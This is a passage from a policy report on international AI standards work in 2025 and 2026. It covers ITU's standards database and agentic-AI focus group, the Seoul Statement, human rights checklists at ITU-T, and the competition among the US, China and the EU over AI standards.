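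Philippe Metzger, who heads IEC, called the database a "stepping stone" and said that standards bodies would ultimately have to answer for the real effects of their standards. Onoe argued for it by saying that no single organisation can cover every area of technology, so each needs a full picture of what the others are doing. IEEE's president, Kathleen Kramer, compared the goal of better collaboration to world peace, which everyone supports without knowing how to achieve.

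Metzger's answer is reasonable for a first version, particularly since people have to find conflicting standards before they can reconcile them. But the database could do more without requiring ITU to judge the standards. ITU lists no field for whether two standards conflict, whether a country's law refers to a standard, or whether an independent group has tested it. Publishers could report these facts, and others could check them.

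ITU allows for information on use cases, with a link, which is the closest the database comes to showing whether anyone uses a standard. The value of this information depends on who supplies it. A report from a hospital that applied a health standard and found problems would be much more informative than a publisher's description of a successful pilot. If a committee found an existing standard through the database and dropped its plan to write another, that would be a better sign of the database's success than visitor numbers.

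### AI agents and the July 2026 summit

At the next AI for Good summit, in July 2026, ITU announced a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. Agentic AI was a fast-growing new subject for standards bodies to coordinate. An AI agent is software that works out how to achieve a goal and then acts for its user, often by operating other programs or dealing with other agents.

The focus group is to work on the identity and trustworthiness of AI agents, and on how people can keep control when agents make payments or operate critical infrastructure. If an agent buys a plane ticket for someone, for example, the airline needs to know whom the agent represents and how much it may spend. A digital credential could show both, but not whether the agent will keep to its limit or whether a malicious web page could trick it into buying something else.

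According to ITU (2026), the group plans to produce common definitions, designs for identity systems, security benchmarks and a roadmap for coordinating standards work. The definitions would fill a gap in the database, at least for agents. The group is open to any interested expert and was due to meet in Paris in November 2026 and in Geneva in January 2027.

The focus group's parent, Study Group 17, has started its own work before the results are in. In April 2026 it created a new Question on the security of AI, the kind of topic that the TSAG working party had proposed in January. By the end of its June meeting it had 25 work items on agents, 17 of them new, according to ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). They cover subjects including identity, security testing and the data that agents handle. Several could settle terms or designs before the focus group has finished discussing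 them, so the two groups will have to coordinate closely even though both are part of ITU.

Study Group 17 sent that update to IETF and its research counterpart, and asked them to share their plans, map their work against the 25 items and consider a common approach to identity for agents and humans. IETF's answers could reveal overlaps while most of the ITU texts are still drafts.

The role of ISO and IEC is less clear. ITU's announcement of the focus group does not mention either organisation, and the June letter lists no one to be copied for information. Study Group 17 may have written to them separately. It plans to liaise with JTC 1's security subcommittee, SC 27, on one of the new items, on agents in public health services. The two groups could extend their existing joint work to agents without setting up another group.

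## The Seoul summit and the dispute over who shapes AI standards, 2025 to 2026

ISO, IEC and ITU held the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, and the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards hosted it. South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, opened the summit. Speakers came from the World Bank, the World Trade Organization and the Council of Europe, among others. The programme covered AI governance and risk, standards and conformity assessment, digital infrastructure, and help for emerging economies.

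The organisers have published two attendance figures. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), a press release from the first morning, gave an expected attendance of more than 300 people from 65 countries. ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards* reported those numbers as actual attendance. In January, ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) put the total at about 270 people from 49 countries. The later figure is probably more accurate, since the press release went out before the summit was over. Attendance was by personal invitation, according to Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards*.

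Tech.eu and the British industry association techUK (2025) called Seoul the first such summit, but ITU counts one in New Delhi in 2024. ITU organised the New Delhi summit "in partnership with" ISO and IEC, whereas all three co-organised the Seoul summit, which may explain the difference. ITU's January report gives no date or host for a third, despite the earlier call for annual summits.

The summit's main product was the Seoul Statement, a one-page text with four commitments. ISO, IEC and ITU released it at 9 a.m. on the first day, so the summit's discussions cannot have shaped it.

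### What the commitments ask of a committee

Suppose an SC 42 working group is drafting a standard for testing software that ranks job applicants.

The first commitment is to "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions" in standards. Besides measuring the software's accuracy on a set of old CVs, the group would then have to consider how recruiters use the ranking, for instance whether they ever look below the top ten names, and whether a rejected applicant can challenge the result. It would need members who have studied hiring. Some of this work had begun before Seoul. *AI governance and standards*, a 2025 paper by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), describes ISO/IEC 42005, a standard for assessing how an AI system may affect individuals and organisations.

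On human rights, ISO, IEC and ITU promise only to "deepen the understanding" of how rights and standards affect each other, which they could do without changing any standard. The next sentence is stronger, calling for standards to be developed with human rights in mind throughout an AI system's life. To do that, a working group would have to identify the rights at stake, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, and turn each into a requirement an engineer can check. For example, a standard might require developers to report error rates separately for men and women.

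The third commitment is to strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies standards. To meet it, the group would need to hear from job applicants, trade unions and small employers while it could still change the draft. The Statement describes standards processes as already inclusive. A month earlier, ITU's *Human rights in standards development organizations and other relevant organizations* (2025) had called many of them effectively "pay-to-play".

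The last commitment, on training programmes run jointly by governments and companies, requires little work from people drafting standards, though they might write a guide for small employers.

None of the four has a deadline, a measure of success or a named body responsible for it. One reason may be that the three organisations' leaders cannot simply instruct the committees, whose work depends on members. Kim called the Statement an inspiring blueprint, according to techUK, but a committee would need much more detailed instructions to act on it.

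### Human rights at ITU-T, from a survey to draft guidelines

The best-documented follow-up is in ITU-T, where work began before the summit. In May 2025, TSAG asked ITU's staff to survey the leaders of its study groups about human rights and to find out what other standards bodies do about them.

The survey went to about 120 chairs, vice-chairs and staff, and 55 replied. ITU (2025) reported that 84% of respondents thought human rights were at least moderately relevant to their group's work, and 56% said their group took them into account. Only 33% said their group had any process or discussion for doing so, and 39% didn't know. A procedure that the people running a group don't know about is unlikely to have much effect. The share of all those surveyed who consider human rights relevant may be lower than 84%, because people who care about the subject were more likely to answer.

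Study Group 17 revised proposals that contained potentially harmful language after experts commented on them, but no rule required anyone to check for it, so catching it depended largely on which experts took part. When asked what would help, 79% of those who answered wanted examples from other standards bodies, 62% wanted training, and only 10% chose accountability mechanisms.

The comparative study's examples included ETSI, the European telecommunications body, which was planning to have committees ask whether their work was likely to affect human rights at three stages: when they approved a project, when the draft was mature and before publication. If so, they would consult an expert.

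At TSAG's meeting in January 2026, the Seoul Statement was on the agenda "for information", while the survey and the study were listed for discussion. All 27 EU member states, the EU, Georgia, Montenegro and Ukraine submitted a joint paper in response. ITU's *Summary of contributions of the second TSAG meeting* (2026) describes the paper as six-point guidance that draws on the Seoul Statement. So within two months, governments had made modest use of the Statement by citing it in a negotiation.

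Their paper proposed a checklist to assess how ITU-T's standards might affect human rights. ITU's *(Draft) Report of the meeting of WP1/TSAG* (2026) records a long discussion. Some delegations said that ITU-T should keep to its technical mandate and leave human rights assessments to governments or other UN bodies. Others supported a checklist. Participants also raised concerns about extra work and political risk, and there was confusion about what the checklist would contain. One participant suggested copying ETSI's checklist, which ETSI's board had only just approved and nobody had tested. The meeting reached no agreement. The chair invited the supporters to come back with actual questions, and noted that they could also take the matter to ITU's higher bodies.

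By July, TSAG's group on working methods was discussing draft guidelines, according to *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026), a presentation to internet engineers by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). The guidelines contain 15 screening questions, for use before work begins, once a draft exists and before adoption, and provide for a paragraph on human rights considerations. They are close to the checklist that failed in January, although reluctant governments may find "guidelines" easier to accept. OHCHR was still asking for comments. TSAG next meets from 11 to 15 January 2027, according to ITU, and the working party responsible had planned no meeting of its own before then.

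ISO and IEC were at an earlier stage when ITU's staff compared them in autumn 2025. ISO favoured training and pilot projects. Its national members set their own priorities, so practice varied widely. IEC was still considering which pilots to run.

Gender is a precedent for how human rights could enter ISO's procedures. Since 2016, the UN Economic Commission for Europe has promoted standards that take account of gender, and ISO, IEC and ITU signed its gender declaration. ISO has required proposers to answer a question on gender since October 2026. If human rights took as long, counting from the Seoul Statement, ISO would require a similar question in about 2035. The commission plans to adapt its gender method to human rights, which could shorten the wait.

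### Who can afford to take part

Companies with more money have an advantage in most standards bodies. ITU's comparative study attributes this to membership fees, travel costs and limited access to working documents. OHCHR describes the Global South as "dramatically underrepresented" and adds that small companies participate little and English dominates. Tech.eu makes a similar complaint about Europe's startups.

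The case for involving companies is that they understand the technology and have to make the standards work. ICC also argues that international standards help small firms by giving them a recognised way to satisfy customers and regulators in many countries. But a small firm can get this benefit from using a standard even if it had no influence on the text.

ITU-T's leadership is less dominated by rich countries than the criticism suggests. Excluding ITU staff, nine of the survey's respondents came from Africa and seven from Europe. But a vice-chair's post doesn't pay for engineers to write proposals or for flights to Geneva. South Africa told the January meeting that members had to attend plenary sessions in person to take part in decisions, and that few fellowships were available. It asked for a way to participate online.

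CADE's *ITU updates guidelines for remote participation in standards meetings* reports that ITU has since revised its guidance on remote participation. Australia, Canada, Sudan and the United Kingdom had wanted to make the guidance a Recommendation, but it remains a supplement. For South Africa, the important question is whether a remote delegate can object when the plenary makes a decision.

Civil society groups have even less money, and often no obvious way to join standards work. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies and human rights groups, spoke at the summit, and its *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) asks for "holistic support" so that civil society groups can take part. But a place on a panel is easier to arrange than years of committee work. Even access to documents can be a problem. ITU's *Follow up to the Human Rights and Standardization* (2026),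 the public record of the joint European paper on human rights, restricts the full text to holders of an ITU members' account, so many of the organisations that know most about the subject cannot read it.

Four organisations, representing trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses, take part directly in the technical work of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. They have a formal right to give an opinion on drafts, and the arrangement works because the EU funds them. The Seoul Statement includes no funding, so its promise of inclusion will depend on whether governments or companies provide some.

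### Whether consensus is too slow

ICC, which favours standards, concedes that writing them is often slow compared with the pace of AI. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that AI agents' capacity to do software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least three times while a committee spent two years writing a standard for testing agents.

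ICC replies that standards can still respond faster than regulation. That is true in many cases, but it is a low bar.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more useful response. In its "Zero Drafts" pilot, NIST picks a subject, publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone interested and writes a full draft. It then submits this nearly finished text to a standards body. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* says the pilot is producing documents on two of the four subjects originally offered. The process might also increase participation, since anyone can comment by email for free. But it would give a US government agency a good deal of influence over the final text, because NIST writes the first draft.

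Reaching consensus also accounts for only part of the delay. NIST sorts possible subjects by how ready they are for standards. It considers terminology and testing methods urgent and ready, but finds that measuring energy use needs more scientific work and that explaining why a model gave a particular answer needs foundational research. A faster committee would not help with explaining models' answers, and might do harm by settling on a bad method early.

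### Engineers and questions of rights

The delegations that opposed a checklist had a reasonable point about the lack of expertise. OHCHR itself says that few people in standards bodies know about human rights and few in human rights organisations know about standards. ITU's comparative study found that technical experts sometimes regard human rights as "too political". The study attributes this mostly to uncertainty about how to turn a right into an engineering decision.

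Yet technical committees do make decisions that affect rights. ITU-T has Recommendations on emergency telephone numbers and on human exposure to electromagnetic fields. In the hiring example, legislators should decide whether employers may use software to rank applicants, but how to measure whether the software rejects more women than men is a technical question that the working group will settle, even if it does so by omitting the test.

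A common compromise is to tell users of a standard to follow "applicable legal requirements". The Global Network Initiative objects that this gives people different protection in different countries, and wants standards based on international human rights norms. That would be fairer to the applicants but harder to agree on, because delegates from countries with weaker protections would have to accept it. A voluntary standard also cannot override those countries' laws. Requiring developers to measure and publish the error rates, while leaving the legal limit to each country, seems a more achievable first step.

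OHCHR maintains that paying attention to human rights improves standards without slowing the work. ETSI's checkpoints would be a good way to test the claim about speed, if ETSI records how long projects take with and without them. The Internet Engineering Task Force does not require a section on human rights in its specifications, but it already requires one on security in every specification, so engineers are used to this kind of routine.

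### How much say governments should have through ITU

Some critics object to ITU in particular. Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, warned in *Advocacy Bytes* (2024) that certain states wanted to extend the remit of ITU's Study Group 13 from networks into areas such as AI. It argued that this would endanger human rights because ITU's discussions are closed and governments control them. Work might move to ITU from bodies where companies, engineers and civil society have more influence.

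Companies take part in ITU-T, and not all businesses are hostile to it. ICC lists ITU among prominent "international and market-driven standards bodies", alongside ISO and the Internet Engineering Task Force. ICC objects to participants of any kind using standards projects to pursue their policy or trade interests.

Governments have used their power both to advance work and to hold it up. At ITU's 2024 assembly they adopted a resolution on the metaverse, which Global Partners Digital (2024) acknowledged was the first from ITU to include express human rights language. Fifteen months later, governments disagreed about a checklist and got no further than discussing it. The criticism is strongest on openness, because ITU could be more open simply by publishing proposals like the European one. It is weaker on power, since Recommendations are voluntary unless a law adopts them, and ITU's members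 limited their 2024 resolution on AI largely to telecommunications.

### Standards in the politics of 2026

The United States opposes much AI regulation while competing hard for influence over AI standards. These positions are compatible, because a government can reject binding rules and still want engineers to agree on a common test. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to advanced models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Tanner and colleagues report that at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance the following month, the US was represented by a White House adviser who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

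NIST is heavily involved in such agreements, contributing to more than a dozen SC 42 projects and providing the editor for one on a common format for reporting AI incidents. It supports voluntary, industry-led standards, and it also wants the United States to be "preeminent" in them and to counter the growing influence of adversaries. The second aim is slightly at odds with the first, because a government that treats standards as a contest between countries gives other governments a reason to do the same.

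China is competing to shape AI standards. It is leading work on 78 international ones, in fields including data governance and human-computer interaction, according to *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026), a November report in the Guangzhou newspaper 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily). Leading a project gives a country early influence over the text, but the other members still have to agree to it. A raw count also gives a minor technical report the same weight as a widely used management standard, so the figure is better evidence of China's effort than of its control over the standards.

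China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Participants in a policy discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described it as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. For now, China has more to gain from the committees it already works in.

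In the EU, standards are more closely tied to regulation. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows the finished versions is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Following them is formally optional, but a company that doesn't has to prove compliance another way. ISO and IEC standards have this effect only if the European bodies adopt them. ICC worries that Europe will end up with slightly different requirements from everyone else, and wants regional standards to be identical to international ones wherever possible.

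An American company can therefore support a standard in SC 42 and oppose the same text once a European law refers to it. It also has a reason to argue for a weaker text from the start. The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, and its AI standards committee had approved its first standard by the summer of 2026.

Participants in the same policy discussion thought that the United States and China might also split over standards for AI agents. ITU-T's security group is drafting its own texts on agents, while NIST is working on technical agent protocols, some of which are created outside the formal standards bodies. If the two efforts produce incompatible ways for an agent to prove whom it represents, an airline selling tickets to agents from both countries would have to support both methods.
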